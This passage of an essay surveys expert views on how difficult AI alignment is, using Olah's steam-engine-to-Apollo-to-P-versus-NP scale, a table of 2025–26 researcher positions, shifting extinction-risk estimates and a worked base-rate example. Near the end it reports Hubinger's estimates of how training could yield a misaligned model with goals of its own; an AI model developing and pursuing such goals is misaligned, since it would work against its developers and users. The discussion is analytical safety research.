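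Olah said that the views of Anthropic's staff averaged out to something close to "a uniform prior over possibilities", meaning that the average gave each level of difficulty about the same chance. There was no real empirical evidence at the time on how hard alignment would be.

People also disagree about what the scale measures. One commenter on the steam-engine essay thinks it measures total hours of work. But Apollo employed far more people than have ever worked on P versus NP, and it isn't obvious that a government could get a proof by hiring more mathematicians. Another commenter takes "steam engine" to mean that current methods will keep working all the way to superintelligence. On that reading, a problem that allows only one try is harder than the steam engine by definition.

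By 2025 and 2026, researchers had more evidence but still disagreed widely. Hubinger and the steam-engine essay refer to the scale directly. The other placements below are inferences from what each researcher wrote.

| Source | Date | Position on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Garriga-Alonso | November 2025 | Near trivial: current tools will probably be enough |
| Hubinger | November 2025 | Apollo is very possible; P versus NP is less likely |
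| Steam-engine essay | Winter 2025–26 | Probably harder than the steam engine, which could itself be deadly |
| Leike | January 2026 | Easy so far and increasingly solvable, but superintelligence could be extremely hard |
| Barak | March 2026 | Between the steam engine and Apollo: many rounds of experiments, not one clever idea |

Estimates of the danger have also changed. Transformer reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, who designed the Safeguarded AI program, cut his probability of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Such estimates are an imperfect measure of how hard alignment is, because they also depend on how people respond. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, thinks the risk would be lower if the world tried very hard. The computer scientist Stuart Russell believes that safe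 AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation.

### What a base rate hides

A base rate averages over problems from every level of Olah's scale. Suppose a reference class contains 100 programs. Four are as hard as the steam engine, with a 60% chance each of success within ten years. Sixteen are as hard as Apollo, with a 10% chance each, and the other 80 have essentially no chance. The expected number of successes is 2.4 + 1.6 = 4, so the base rate is 4%, although no program in the class has a 4% chance.

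In a second class, each of the 100 programs has a 4% chance. A funder who counted successes after ten years would expect the same total from both classes. If the programs that failed kept going, each with the same odds as before, the success rate for the next decade would still be 4% in the second class but would fall to 2.5% in the first, because most of the easy problems would already be solved.

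The starting estimate of 3% or 4% for an alignment moonshot has the same limitation. It is reasonable for a funder who can't tell which kind of problem alignment is, but it doesn't show where alignment falls on the scale. The average can also exaggerate what a moonshot would add. In the first class, 2.4 of the 4 percentage points come from the easiest problems. If alignment turns out to be that easy, ordinary methods will probably solve it without a moonshot.

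Only evidence about AI systems themselves can narrow the range. In early 2024, Hubinger estimated the chance of catastrophe from each of three ways that training could produce a misaligned model. He gave 5–10% for training large models to predict text, 10–15% for later training that accidentally favors a misaligned character, and 20–25% for extensive training on long real-world tasks. By late 2025 he had cut the first figure to 1–5%, because much larger models still hadn't developed goals of their own from predicting text. He remained most worried about long tasks, since developers had barely begun that kind of training.
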